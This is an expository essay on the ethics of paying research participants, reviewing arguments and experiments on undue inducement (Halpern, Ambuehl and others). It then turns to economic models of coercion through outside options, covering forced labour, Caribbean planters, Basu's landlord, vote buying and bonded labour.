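2. A trial is ethical only if its risks are reasonable in light of the possible medical benefit to participants and the value of the knowledge it should produce. Ethics committees must check this without counting payment as a benefit.
3. So people who join an ethical trial do not take unreasonable risks by joining.
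4. So an otherwise ethical trial cannot unduly induce anyone to join.

Under the payment rule in step 2, committees can't count money as a benefit. If they could, a company might get approval for a very dangerous trial just by paying enough. A trial therefore has to be reasonable without payment, and adding payment doesn't make it less reasonable. Largent and Fernandez Lynch compare this to paying a neighbour, Cate, to shovel snow. If it would be reasonable for her to do it for nothing, it doesn't become unreasonable when someone offers her $1,000. But if she has a heart condition that makes shovelling deadly, the offer could be an undue inducement.

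As Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* argues, only the condition about serious risk matters ethically. On Emanuel's view, critics of the payment in Rennes should have asked whether the trial's risks were reasonable given what was known beforehand. If they were, €19,000 would have been acceptable, and if not, the researchers should not have run the trial even with unpaid volunteers.

This seems right about when a trial should go ahead, but it is less convincing about consent, which can be invalid even if no harm follows, as when someone agrees to a safe haircut under threat. Suppose a student was so dazzled by the offer of a year's wages that they could not take in anything else about a study. If the study was harmless, Emanuel's definition implies that there was no undue inducement, but the student's consent could still be defective. Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller, whom Millum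 and Garnett quote, call an inducement undue only if it predictably triggers decisions that are irrational given the person's own settled and reasonable values. Their definition does not mention harm, so it allows that an ethical trial could in principle unduly induce someone.

Joan McGregor objects that Emanuel's definition leaves out cases like Feinberg's millionaire, in which the mother may be thinking very clearly. McGregor would treat undue inducements as coercive offers, and sees the ban on them as a way to protect people with few alternatives. Her view accounts for what is disturbing about the millionaire's offer, but it makes undue inducement depend on a lack of alternatives, which doesn't by itself invalidate consent. It also gives no reason to think a smaller payment would be better.

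### The pianist and the liars

Committees approve a trial for a group, but joining may be unreasonable for one member even if it is reasonable for most. In a second 2017 article, *Paying Research Participants: The Outsized Influence of "Undue Influence"*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch imagine a trial that risks causing numbness in the hands and feet. A concert pianist is no more likely than anyone else to go numb, but could lose their livelihood if it happened. No committee would think to exclude pianists. A devout Jehovah's Witness might also be tempted by a well-paid study that involves a blood transfusion. The step from 2 to 3 fails for these people because joining may be unreasonable for them even though the trial is ethical.

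The problem arises only if the person knows about the special risk. Someone with an undetected allergy to a new preservative may suffer badly, but the money hasn't clouded their judgement of a danger they couldn't have known about. Even the pianist may have thought it through, since a pianist about to lose their home might reasonably accept a small chance of numbness for a large sum. Outsiders can rarely tell whether money has clouded someone's judgement, so a surprising decision is weak evidence of undue inducement.

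Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, treat undue influence as a corruption of judgement and regard most research incentives as innocuous. Their exceptions include people who have a strong objection of principle and will take part only for a relatively large sum, such as the Jehovah's Witness. Largent and Fernandez Lynch deny that having to pay a lot is a warning sign, because people may just dislike needles or spending two weeks in a clinic. Both points seem reasonable. A committee cannot tell from the amount alone whether a payment is overcoming boredom or a religious conviction, but a researcher who learns of the conviction has good reason to talk to the person before enrolling them.

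The committee's review also doesn't protect people who lie about their eligibility. In one of Largent and Fernandez Lynch's examples, Ashley hides a history of cancer to join a trial that pays well but tests a treatment that could make cancer more likely to return. The committee found the risks reasonable only for people without that history. Under Emanuel's definition, the payment may have unduly induced her, even though the trial was ethical for the people it was meant to recruit.

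Brian joins a weight-loss study while secretly taking part in another one. The rule against this exists only to keep the data clean, so he runs no extra risk and may be making a sensible decision for himself. Under Emanuel's definition, this is not undue inducement. Largent and Fernandez Lynch extend the definition to include cases like his, partly because participants often can't tell which exclusion rules protect them and which protect the science. They acknowledge that some readers will resist this extension.

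There is good reason not to call Brian's lie undue influence. It is a serious problem for the researchers, but nothing in the example suggests that his judgement was bad or his consent invalid. The term would also then cover both damage to a person's decision and damage to a study. Researchers can deal with lies like these more directly by testing participants instead of relying on their answers, or by checking registries for people enrolled in other trials. Largent and Fernandez Lynch recommend both, and accept that limiting payment may also be necessary in extreme cases.

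### A hundred dollars in a poor country

Millum and Garnett describe a trial of a blood pressure drug in a low-income country in sub-Saharan Africa. The trial is not excessively risky, and participants who finish it receive about $100. Most people in the area live on less than a dollar a day, so $100 is more than three months' income for them. The chair of the local ethics committee calls the payment coercive and wants to reduce it dramatically.

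Millum and Garnett think the participants' consent is valid, because the researchers do not owe them $100, so offering it only to those who join is not a threat. But they think the chair's concern has a real basis. A participant who sees no other way out of dire poverty, and has no interest in the research, is subject to the researchers' will, as the poor kidney seller was to the buyer's. By contrast, American students paid $5,000 for up to ten days in an influenza study are usually not subject to anyone's will in this sense, because most could manage without the money.

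Cutting the payment is therefore a poor remedy. Someone desperate enough to take part for $10 is no freer than someone who would do it only for $100, and they end up with less money. A big enough cut could remove the subjection, since nobody joins a study to escape poverty if it only reimburses parking, but it would also remove the benefit. Millum and Garnett suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or who share the aims of the research, or paying enough to make up for the harm of subjection. They admit that recruiting people with acceptable alternatives would deny the money to those who need it most.

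Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch reply in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that there is no subjection here, because the researchers did not take away the participants' other options and so did not make the trial the only way out of poverty. Millum and Garnett could answer that there was no way out until the researchers offered one, and that the researchers chose its terms. The dispute is largely about what it means to make something a person's only option. It matters less for the ethics committee, because both sides think that the consent is valid and that paying more is better.

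### How low pay can exploit participants

A committee that cuts a payment to prevent undue inducement may help researchers exploit participants. Suppose a fair price for clearing snow is $50 and someone offers Cate $10, take it or leave it. If she needs the $10, she may knowingly accept. She gives valid consent and is better off, but the other person has taken unfair advantage of her. Researchers can do the same to participants who have no better way to earn money.

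Ballantyne, in *Benefits to research subjects in international trials* (2006), examined this supposed conflict between undue inducement and exploitation using evidence on participants' motives and on how payment affects their behaviour. *Resuscitating undue inducement* (2008) summarises her as concluding that there is little support for the claim that payment distorts people's assessment of risk, and that sponsors from rich countries who are worried about exploitation should offer more.

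Too much caution about large payments can do considerable harm. Suppose €1,900 was a fair price for the trial in Rennes, and a cautious committee had reduced it to €500. If all 128 participants had still enrolled, they would have lost €179,200 between them. The cut might have kept out one or two pianists, but most of those who lost money would have had good judgement anyway. Low pay can also make it harder to recruit. A study of 787 cancer trials found that 18 per cent had closed with too few participants or were recruiting at less than half the target rate after three years or more. A trial that fails in this way may have exposed people to risks without producing any useful results. Better pay would not fix every such trial, since people also stay away for other reasons.

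Largent and Fernandez Lynch argue that committees cannot fully avoid both undue influence and underpayment, and should worry more about underpayment because it affects far more people. They point out that under the Common Rule, committees have to minimise the possibility of undue influence, not eliminate it. To set a fair payment, they start from what local people would normally earn for similar time and burdens outside research, and also take risk into account. A homeless participant should get the same as anyone else, even if nobody else would hire them.

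This is a good argument for raising many payments, but it depends on committees judging risk well. Largent and colleagues accept that if committees can't do this reliably, researchers should not invite people to take part, whatever they pay. Low pay would not solve that problem, because the most desperate volunteers would still take the same risks, for less money.

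## Experiments on payment and judgement

More people will join a medical trial for $500 than for nothing, just as more people will clean gutters if they are paid. The increase doesn't show that the money has distorted their judgement. If large payments do distort judgement, they should make people less sensitive to risk, so that a danger that would normally put them off no longer does.

Suppose that without payment, 40 per cent of people who think a trial is safe would join it, and 25 per cent of those who think it risky. The odds of joining are then 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, so seeing the trial as risky halves the odds. Now suppose researchers offer money and 60 per cent of the first group join. If the money has only made people more willing, perceived risk should still halve the odds, and about 43 per cent of the second group should join. If 60 per cent of the second group join too, the money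 has removed the effect of perceived risk. Statisticians measure this change with an interaction odds ratio, which is 1 if perceived risk matters as much as before and 2 if the payment cancels a halving of the odds.

Even a high ratio would not prove that people had decided badly. Someone offered a million dollars could sensibly ignore the difference between two small risks. Ignoring it for a few hundred dollars would be much harder to justify and would suggest poor judgement.

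### Two trials inside real trials

Most experiments on this question have asked people about imaginary trials. Scott Halpern, a physician and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues randomly varied how much money they offered people to join two real trials (described in The Hospitalist, 2021). One compared ways of helping people with major depression stop smoking. The other tested whether turning exercise into a game would get hospital patients out of bed and walking.

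| Trial | Payment | People asked | Agreed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $0 | 216 | 47 (22%) |
| Smoking | $200 | 217 | 78 (36%) |
| Smoking | $500 | 221 | 104 (47%) |
| Walking | $0 | 216 | 98 (45%) |
| Walking | $100 | 212 | 102 (48%) |
| Walking | $300 | 214 | 92 (43%) |

In the smoking trial, each step up in payment raised the odds of joining by about 70 per cent. In the walking trial, payment made no significant difference. Halpern thinks this was because the walking trial was less risky and more people were willing to join anyway, so there were fewer people whom payment could persuade.

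To test for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues asked people to rate the risks on a ten-point scale and checked whether these ratings had less influence on those offered more money. They used a non-inferiority design, which assumes that a problem exists unless the data rule it out. They decided in advance that an interaction odds ratio of 2.0 or more would count as undue inducement. According to Physician's Weekly, the upper limits of the confidence intervals were 1.15 for the smoking trial and 0.99 for the walking trial, both well below 2.0.

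The smoking trial is a much better test of whether money makes people ignore risks, because nearly half of its participants thought it carried risks. Fewer than a tenth thought so in the walking trial, and it is hard to detect this effect in people who don't think there are any risks.

Halpern and colleagues also checked whether money had a stronger effect on people with lower incomes, and found no sign of it in either trial. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payments were associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. These findings are some reassurance about fairness, at least for sums of this size.

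### What the 2.0 margin allows

Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) welcomed the data in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, a commentary published with the results, but doubted that the data could settle the ethical question. One of their objections is that some ethicists define an inducement as undue if it distorts how people perceive the risks, whereas the main test measured how much perceived risk influenced people's decisions. Halpern himself had used those ethicists' definition in the plan for the trials, *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)* (Halpern and Stephens-Shields, 2019), which describes the worry as one about payments "blunting" people's perceptions of risk.

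The difference matters because the main test could miss someone whom the money had persuaded that the trial was safe. That person would report a low risk and join, which would look like a sensible decision. However, Halpern and colleagues also found that the size of the payment had no significant effect on the risk ratings themselves, how long people spent on the risk sections of the consent form or how well they understood the trial. This largely answers the objection, though a failure to find a difference is weaker evidence than a test designed to rule one out.

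Ngo and colleagues also objected to the margin. Suppose 40 per cent of people offered money enrol, whether or not they think the risk is high. If enrolment among unpaid people falls from 40 to 25 per cent when they think the risk is high, the ratio is 2.0 and the payment counts as undue. If it falls to 26 per cent, the ratio is about 1.9 and the payment counts as acceptable. Ngo and colleagues argue that researchers cannot determine by experiment where to draw this line, because it depends on how much influence is ethically acceptable.

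Halpern and colleagues acknowledged that they had no evidence to guide their choice of margin. They calculated afterwards that margins as low as 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial would have led to the same conclusion. These figures seem inconsistent with the upper limits of 1.15 and 0.99, which appear to allow much stricter margins, unless the two calculations measured perceived risk in different units. If 1.6 is the right figure, the smoking trial could not rule out that payment completely cancels a fall in enrolment from 40 to 30 per cent, an effect many people would consider large enough to worry about.

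In his reply, Halpern agreed that the study had not answered every question about payment, but said that "an ounce of data is worth a pound of conjecture". He also agreed that non-inferiority designs are unfamiliar to most ethicists, but saw this as no reason to avoid them. He did not explain in the reply why 2.0 was the right margin. He and his critics agree that people who want to limit payments should now provide a usable criterion for when a payment is undue. Ngo and colleagues doubt that sums of $100 to $500 would meet it.

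### Paying people to eat insects

People can also misjudge a risk because they avoid learning about it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine once warned that women offered more for their eggs would be more likely to discount the risks. It advised that payments of $5,000 or more needed justification and payments above $10,000 were inappropriate. It agreed to remove these figures when it settled an antitrust case.

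The economist Sandro Ambuehl tested this idea with insects because buying kidneys would have been illegal. *The Ethics and Economics of Incentivizing the Uninformed* (2017) describes how he offered students $3 or $30 to eat a set amount of insects, such as mole crickets, silkworm pupae or beetle larvae. After learning the payment, they could choose between a video about why they might want to eat insects and one about why they might not. Those offered $30 were significantly more interested in the encouraging video and less interested in the discouraging one.

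The students could have been looking for encouragement for a decision they had already made. To test this, Ambuehl gave some of them no video. Raising the payment increased the number who ate the insects by much more when students could choose a video than when they had none, so the information they chose seems to have changed their decisions.

Ambuehl argues that a Bayesian would behave in much the same way, even though this behaviour looks like the kind of self-deception that critics of high payments fear. A Bayesian revises their beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the option with the best expected result.

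A second kind of experiment makes the reasoning easier to follow. *Testing Undue Inducement* (Ambuehl 2022) describes a registered design in which people are paid to join a venture but lose €100 if it fails. Before deciding, they choose a bold or a cautious adviser. The bold adviser recommends every venture that will succeed and half of those that will fail. The cautious adviser recommends half of those that will succeed and none that will fail.

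Suppose a person faces four ventures, two of which will succeed. The bold adviser recommends three of them on average, including one failure, and the cautious adviser recommends one success. If the person follows the advice, the expected results are:

| Payment for joining | Bold adviser | Cautious adviser | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 40 + 40 − 60 = €20 | €40 | Cautious |
| €60 | 60 + 60 − 40 = €80 | €60 | Bold |

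At €40, joining a failure costs €60 and missing a success costs €40, so it makes sense to choose the adviser who never recommends a failure. At €60, joining a failure costs €40 and missing a success costs €60, so it makes sense to choose the adviser who never misses a success. The higher payment changes which mistake is worse, so the person wants more encouraging advice even though their judgement is the same.

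A preference for encouraging information does not show whether a payment has distorted someone's judgement, because people might choose an encouraging video whether or not they are deceiving themselves.

### When would a cap on payment help?

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) reports two experiments, with 671 and 406 participants, on whether people's decisions left them better or worse off. One of the experiments was on eating insects. A substantial minority of participants made bad decisions. The policy question is whether higher payments made decisions so much worse that it would be better to allow the transaction but limit the payment.

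In the registered design, participants first decide whether to join ventures. Later they say how much equivalent gambles are worth to them, with the chances stated and no mention of advisers or ventures. If someone joined a venture but later puts a negative value on the equivalent gamble, joining was a mistake by their own standards.

People disagree about how heavily to weigh harm against benefit, so Ambuehl asked whether any weight would justify a cap. *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), an earlier paper on the research, describes this criterion. Suppose that a low payment produces benefits of 100 and harms of 50, a high payment produces benefits of 300 and harms of 120, and each unit of harm has weight w. Allowing the low payment requires 100 to exceed 50w, so w must be below 2. Banning the high payment requires 120w to exceed 300, so w must be above 2.5. No weight meets both conditions,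 so anyone who cares enough about harm to ban the high payment should ban the low one too. If the high payment had instead caused harms of 200, any weight between 1.5 and 2 would justify a cap.

In his data, Ambuehl found no weights that would justify a cap on payments. He concludes that researchers should run similar experiments in the field, and that regulators should reconsider limits based on undue inducement unless those results differ drastically from his.

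This is a good test of a policy that applies to everyone, but it is less informative about whether one person's consent is valid. A payment could pass the test because most people benefit from it, even if the money kept a few from understanding what they had agreed to. Ambuehl's result suggests that a cap on payments is a poor way to protect those few, but it doesn't show that their consent is valid.

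### Who accepts the larger payment

Higher pay can also change who takes part. In *Who opts in?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2025) found in theory and in an experiment that payments disproportionately attract people who find it hard to learn about what they are joining. These people also decide with less information, so they are more likely to be disappointed.

An extra $1,000 is unlikely to change the mind of someone who knows exactly what living with one kidney is like. It is more likely to sway someone who is unsure and would find the medical details hard to follow. Both may be deciding sensibly, given how much effort it would take them to learn more. But the people who accept will understand less on average. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart found that this problem gets worse as the payment rises and as the information becomes harder to obtain and process.

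This seems a more serious worry for informed consent than the one about encouraging videos. But it is a weak argument for paying less, since researchers could instead explain the study better and check that people understand it before enrolling them.

### High pay as a warning

People might also treat a large payment as a sign of danger. In *Pill or bill?* (2019), Hoffart and Scheibehenne asked 483 people, recruited online, to judge an imaginary trial of an Ebola vaccine. Some read that each of the 1,000 women taking part would receive $500, and others that each would receive $10,000. On average, the $500 group expected 170 of the women to suffer side effects, while the $10,000 group expected 237.

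These averages leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates in each group, as Hoffart and Scheibehenne had planned before collecting the data. In the remaining sample of 371, the results favoured an effect of payment by a factor of 65. With all 483 people included, the results favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one. Hoffart and Scheibehenne suspect that the many people who answered 0 or 1,000 weren't taking the task seriously. That is plausible, but the finding appears only after removing a fifth of the answers, so it needs support from other studies.

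Another problem is that the wording told respondents the institute would pay each woman "for the risk the participants take" as well as for 40 hours of her time. It is natural to infer from this that a payment 20 times as large is for a bigger risk. People might not make this inference about a trial that pays only for time.

*When money talks* found no overall effect in a similar survey of 1,428 people. The exception was the 27 per cent who thought it more ethical to pay £1,000 than £10,000, who expected about 18 in 100 volunteers to have side effects at the lower payment and about 24 at the higher one. Those who preferred the higher payment expected about 23 at the lower payment and about 22 at the higher one. Peyro-Saint-Paul and colleagues summarise an American experiment by Cryder and colleagues, which found that high payments made people more willing to take part, but also made them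 see more risk and spend longer reading about it.

None of these studies suggests that large payments make people think a trial is safer. If anything, some people become more suspicious. They may be wrong to, because many research institutes don't consider risk when setting payments. *When money talks* also found no sign that a small payment falsely reassures people, since an offer of £50 did not make the trial seem safer than an offer of £1,000.

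In Hoffart and Scheibehenne's final sample, 79 per cent of people also thought higher payments more ethical, and only 3 per cent thought them less ethical. The 3 per cent would have been about 11 per cent under the rule the researchers had originally planned, which ignored views on paying nothing. These were judgements about other people taking part in an imaginary trial, so we can't infer from them how well someone thinks when the $10,000 is real.

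### Payments that people can't resist

A payment might undermine consent even if the person sees the risks clearly. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) accept that little evidence suggests large payments distort risk perception, but think the debate has focused too narrowly on risk. They imagine someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but finds the money impossible to resist. In their view, this person's decision may be involuntary even if the trial is quite safe.

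Al and colleagues would limit incentives to about €100 until there is better evidence. The limit would apply only to money offered purely to persuade people to join, not to expenses or compensation for time and inconvenience. To detect involuntary decisions, they suggest measuring whether people offered more money later regret taking part or drop out more often.

The measures they suggest could easily mislead. In the example of the two advisers, people who follow the cautious adviser at €40 never join a venture that fails, but a third of the ventures people join on the bold adviser's advice at €60 will fail. A perfectly rational person would therefore have more to regret at the higher payment. Dropout could mislead in the opposite direction, because people who need the money may stay in a trial they hate if they are paid only for finishing it.

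A payment that someone can't resist is also hard to distinguish from one that they would be foolish to refuse. In Halpern's smoking trial, 117 of the 221 people offered $500 turned it down, so most of them could resist it. More than 70 per cent of participants at each level of payment said they did not feel coerced. The researchers could not ask people who had refused to take part, but anyone who had joined because they couldn't resist the money would have been among those who answered.

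### Larger sums, poorer people and tailored offers

The experiments with real payments have used fairly small sums. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation*, a review of randomised trials with 6,253 participants, found payments of $2 to $500. The offers of $10,000 were all imaginary. People may well weigh risks sensibly when offered $500 but not when offered enough to pay off all their debts.

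Researchers have also done little to test payments on very poor people. All but one of the trials in the review took place in the United States, and the other was in Scotland. *Incentives and Trust Are the Main Drivers of Recruiting Participants* describes an experiment in six African countries, but the incentive was only two US dollars and people were asked to take a health survey or a blood test. To someone living on less than a dollar a day, the $100 in Millum and Garnett's blood pressure trial is a far larger offer than $500 is to most Americans. Halpern's finding that income made no difference may not apply to people that poor, or to trials with serious risks, which he and his colleagues say still need testing.

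The experiments also offered everyone in a group the same sum, regardless of who they were. A recruiter who knew someone well could tailor the offer to that person. They might offer a tenant who is $640 behind on the rent exactly $640 on the evening before the eviction, or pay someone with a gambling problem in lottery tickets. Ngo and colleagues suggest that incentives aimed at the vulnerabilities of the most underserved people could be undue. To test this, researchers could compare a standard payment with a tailored offer of the same value, and see whether risk has less influence on the people who receive the tailored offer.

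## Agreement when one side sets the other's alternatives

A recruiter who offers a tenant $640 just before an eviction ordinarily has no control over the eviction. But if the recruiter is also the landlord, they can decide whether it goes ahead, which affects how badly the tenant needs the money.

Economists use a participation constraint to predict whether someone will accept a proposal. The person accepts if accepting is at least as good for them as refusing. What they get by refusing is their outside option. In the notation used earlier for threats and offers, they accept if a is at least r.

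A proposer can meet this constraint by raising a or by lowering r. Suppose a tenant would want $800 to spend two weeks in a clinic for a drug trial. A stranger running the trial would have to pay the full $800, while a landlord who will charge the tenant an extra $600 in rent for refusing would have to pay only $200. Either offer gives the tenant just enough reason to accept, so economists can predict that the tenant will agree without deciding whether the landlord has coerced them.

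### An employer who buys guns

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) use the constraint to work out how much coercion an employer would buy. In their model, the employer buys coercion g and offers a contract to a worker whose outside option is worth ū. A worker who refuses gets only ū − g, because the employer hurts them before they get away. They call g "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly judges. The employer has to buy the guns in advance to make the threat believable, but a worker who accepts never suffers the penalty for refusing.

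In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a worker could get 10 elsewhere and needs another 4 to make up for the effort the job takes. If the employer spends g²/10 on g units of coercion, the worker will accept a wage of 14 − g. The employer minimises the total cost, (14 − g) + g²/10, by choosing g = 5 and paying a wage of 9.

| | No coercion | Five units of coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 14 | 9 |
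| Cost of coercion | 0 | 2.5 |
| Employer's total cost | 14 | 11.5 |
| Worker's gain from accepting, after effort | 10 | 5 |
| Worker's gain from refusing | 10 | 5 |

The employer stops at 5 units because each unit cuts the wage by 1, and while the fifth costs only 0.9, a sixth would cost 1.1. The worker loses 5, but the employer saves only 2.5 because it spends the other 2.5 on guns that are never used.

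In this example, the employer buys 5 units of coercion however good the worker's alternatives are. Acemoglu and Wolitzky get a different result because their employer can't dictate effort. The worker chooses it, it determines the chance of success, and the employer pays a wage only after a success. Each unit of coercion cuts that wage by 1, so it saves money only when the worker succeeds. With the costs in the example, the employer would buy 2 units for a worker who succeeds 40 per cent of the time and 4 units for one who succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Employers who want more effort therefore buy more coercion, and those who can coerce cheaply get more effort from their workers.

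In the full model, coercion always makes the worker worse off and reduces the combined welfare of worker and employer. If coercion is cheap enough, workers put in so much effort that the last of it burdens them more than its output is worth.

Workers with better alternatives get more by leaving and also face less coercion. They are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort, pays out less often and gains less from using coercion to cut the wage.

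Workers are also better off with a less productive employer, because more productive employers coerce them more. Yet the most coerced workers may get the highest wages, since their employers want so much effort from them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to evidence that forced labourers often earn about as much as comparable free workers. Good pay is therefore weak evidence that someone could easily have refused a job.

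Employers can also worsen the alternatives of each other's workers. Suppose a worker who runs away has an even chance of ending up with another employer who uses 5 units of coercion, and otherwise finds free work worth 15. The worker's outside option is then worth 10, as in the example, but it would be worth 15 if no employer used coercion. An employer who takes 10 as the baseline is already benefiting from other employers' coercion.

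This helps with an old dispute about whether a shortage of workers increases or reduces coercion. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable, but it also improves their alternatives, which makes coercing them less profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that better alternatives mattered more in Western Europe after the Black Death. In Eastern Europe, where workers had fewer cities to flee to and foreign demand for farm goods was strong, higher prices may have mattered more, and serfdom spread. Saleh's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor* cites studies of several other places, including 19th-century Britain and Puerto Rico, where trade booms increased coercion.

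### Freed slaves on the sugar islands

After slavery ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies in 1838, planters still had a lot of control over how else their workers could make a living. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015) followed 14 of these colonies until 1913 in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*.

Many former slaves wanted to farm for themselves, but colonial governments kept public land off the market, or sold it only in large lots or at artificially high prices. Taxes on a small plot were often higher than on a large estate. Magistrates, many of whom had been plantation overseers, treated trespassing as theft, so anyone who set foot on an abandoned estate could go to jail. Planters owned the cottages many workers lived in and the gardens they kept. If a worker left mid-season, or refused to work the long hours of the harvest, the planter could evict them and destroy their crops.

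Eviction was a penalty for refusing to work, whereas the restrictions on land applied to everyone, before any planter had offered a job. Both made refusing a worse option, which reduced the wage that planters had to pay.

This was much easier on some islands than on others. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, the same three economists' summary of a later draft, compares Barbados with neighbouring St Vincent. Plantations owned more than 95 per cent of the land in Barbados, so freed people had nowhere else to go. About 70 per cent of St Vincent was public land, much of it fertile but too high for sugar, and freed people settled there, legally or not.

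The economists estimate that halving the plantations' economic power raised wages by 60 per cent, even though the plantations were the main employers and wages normally fall when such employers decline. Lower rates of imprisonment and fewer court cases over trespassing and squatting statistically explain about three-quarters of the rise. UCLA Anderson Review reports that over 76 years wages rose 38 per cent more in Grenada, where the plantations declined, than in Barbados.

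According to the working paper, the price of sugar fell by about three-quarters over the period. In colonies that stopped exporting sugar, wages rose by 20 per cent and the imprisonment rate fell by 53 per cent, while wages fell by 24 per cent in colonies where sugar stayed dominant.

This is good evidence that people's alternatives affected their wages, because planters did not choose the height of the hills or the path of the hurricanes that ruined some estates. It is weaker evidence of how much of the difference was due to coercion, because spare land gives people a better alternative even if policing stays the same, and imprisonment reflects only some of the planters' methods.

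### The landlord and the merchant

A powerful person can worsen someone's alternatives without guns or help from the courts. Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, imagines a labourer who can work for a landlord and who buys goods from a merchant. The landlord is the merchant's bigger customer. He lets it be known that:

- he will not trade with the labourer at all if the labourer rejects his terms;
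- he will stop buying from the merchant if the merchant then goes on selling to the labourer.

A merchant who can keep only one customer will keep the landlord, so a labourer who refuses the job also loses access to the merchant's goods.

Suppose trading with the merchant is worth 5 to the labourer, and the landlord's terms are worth −3 because the wage doesn't make up for the work.

| What the labourer does | Job | Trade with the merchant | Total |
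|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the landlord's terms | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Refuses and loses the merchant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses, if the landlord had no hold over the merchant | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The labourer accepts because 2 is better than 0. Economists had usually assumed that even the greediest landlord could not push a labourer below what he would get without the job, which is 5 here, but Basu's landlord can push him almost to 0.

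Each bargain looks voluntary in isolation. The labourer takes the better of his two options, the merchant keeps his best customer, and the landlord merely decides whom to trade with. The landlord may not even have to announce his conditions if he is known to be vindictive.

Basu argues that the landlord nevertheless coerces the labourer. The labourer, like a mugger's victim but unlike a shopper, can't return to his position before he met the landlord. To find that position, Basu imagines that the three men live on separate islands and that the labourer and landlord have never met. The labourer then has 5, but after meeting the landlord he can have at most 2.

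Basu directs this argument against Milton and Rose Friedman, who wrote that a voluntary exchange happens only if both sides expect to benefit. The Friedmans could reply that the labourer's exchange is not voluntary, so it is no exception to their claim. That is fair, but it means we can't infer that an exchange was voluntary just because both people acted in their own interests.

### Would the landlord carry out the threat?

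If the labourer refuses anyway, the landlord gains nothing by punishing him. The landlord may also have to give up his own supplies to punish a merchant who keeps selling to the labourer. A merchant who realises this might ignore the landlord, and then the labourer has nothing to fear. Basu quotes the economist Amartya Sen on this general problem with threats but doesn't solve it. Basu thinks it reasonable to assume the landlord's threat works, because people do make threats in real life.

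Later work makes the threat more believable. According to Hatlebakk's *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium* (2002), if the three men deal with each other repeatedly, the landlord can give the merchant a share of the extra profit from the labourer's bad contract. The merchant then has his own reason to cooperate. Hatlebakk's *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (2011) shows that with one landlord and several merchants, the threat is credible even if they deal with each other only once, presumably because the landlord can stop buying from one merchant and go to another.

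Hatlebakk tested the model on survey data from Nepal, using the number of landlords, the distance to merchants and outside markets, and the characteristics of the labourers to explain village wages. The results supported the model, including its prediction that the influence exerted through merchants depends on the number of landlords. But the survey did not record threats, and wages could be low in remote villages simply because there are few jobs. The wage data also have problems. Hatlebakk visited some of the villages for *Attached Labor in Nepal* (2004) and found that wages reported as daily pay were sometimes part of long-term contracts missing from the survey. He also found landlords using a mixture of benefits and threats to hold wages below the competitive level, which is more direct evidence of the behaviour Basu had in mind.

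A threat of exclusion can work even if the person in charge can barely punish anyone. In another of Basu's models, an unwanted king counts people as disloyal if they disobey him or deal with anyone disloyal. Suppose each subject would gain 4 by disobeying, but lose 1 from the king's punishment and 10 if everyone else shunned them. A subject who expects the others to stay loyal would lose 7 overall by disobeying, so everyone obeys. They would still obey if the king never punished anyone, because each subject shuns dissenters for fear of being shunned too.

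### Buying a vote for almost nothing

The landlord needs a threat, even an unspoken one, but someone dealing with a group may need only offers. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a developer who wants to buy a green that belongs to three neighbours. Suppose the sale needs two of their three votes and each neighbour would lose the equivalent of $100 if it went through. The developer promises each of them a cent for voting yes, plus $100 if that vote is decisive, meaning that changing it would change the result.

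| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes yes | If this neighbour votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | Gains $0.01 | $0 |
| One yes and one no | Loses $100, receives $100.01 | $0 |
| Both yes | Loses $99.99 | Loses $100 |

Whatever the others do, each neighbour is a cent better off voting yes. So all three vote yes, and no vote is decisive, because the other two are already a majority. The developer pays three cents for a sale that costs the neighbours almost $300. She would do this even if the green were worth only $50 to her.

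The neighbours can see exactly what will happen and still have no reason to vote no. Promising each other that they will vote no doesn't help unless they can make the promise binding.

Dal Bó shows that the method works for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. If the sale needed all three votes, each neighbour could block it, and the developer would have to pay each of them about $100. Ordinary consent resembles unanimity in this respect, because if a surgeon needs my permission, other patients can't outvote me.

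In the version published in 2007, Dal Bó says a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently from others. A secret ballot can prevent this. The bribe also has to be larger if voters have other reasons to avoid voting yes, such as guilt or having to face angry constituents.

A buyer who pays the same for every yes vote has to spend much more. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives an example in which each of three members would lose between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed, and only they know how much. If the members coordinate on the outcome they like best, the buyer can guarantee a win by paying them about 0.89 in total, which is less than the 1.5 they would together lose on average.

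### Choosing bonded labour

In each row of the neighbours' table, a person does best to take the offer, but all the neighbours would be better off if nobody could make the offer. The same can be true of bonded labour, in which a poor worker takes an advance from a landlord and has to work it off for that landlord. Workers often choose these arrangements to avoid hunger. Opponents of a ban argue that it would only take away these workers' best option.

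In *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, Genicot (2001) argues that bonded labour may be the reason workers have no better option. She describes villagers who earn wages only in the harvest season and have to borrow to eat during the rest of the year. They have no property to offer as security, so the only way a bank can punish someone who doesn't repay is to refuse future loans. This punishment is much weaker if the villager can borrow from a landlord instead. The landlord has less need to worry about repayment, because he can deduct the debt from the worker's wages.

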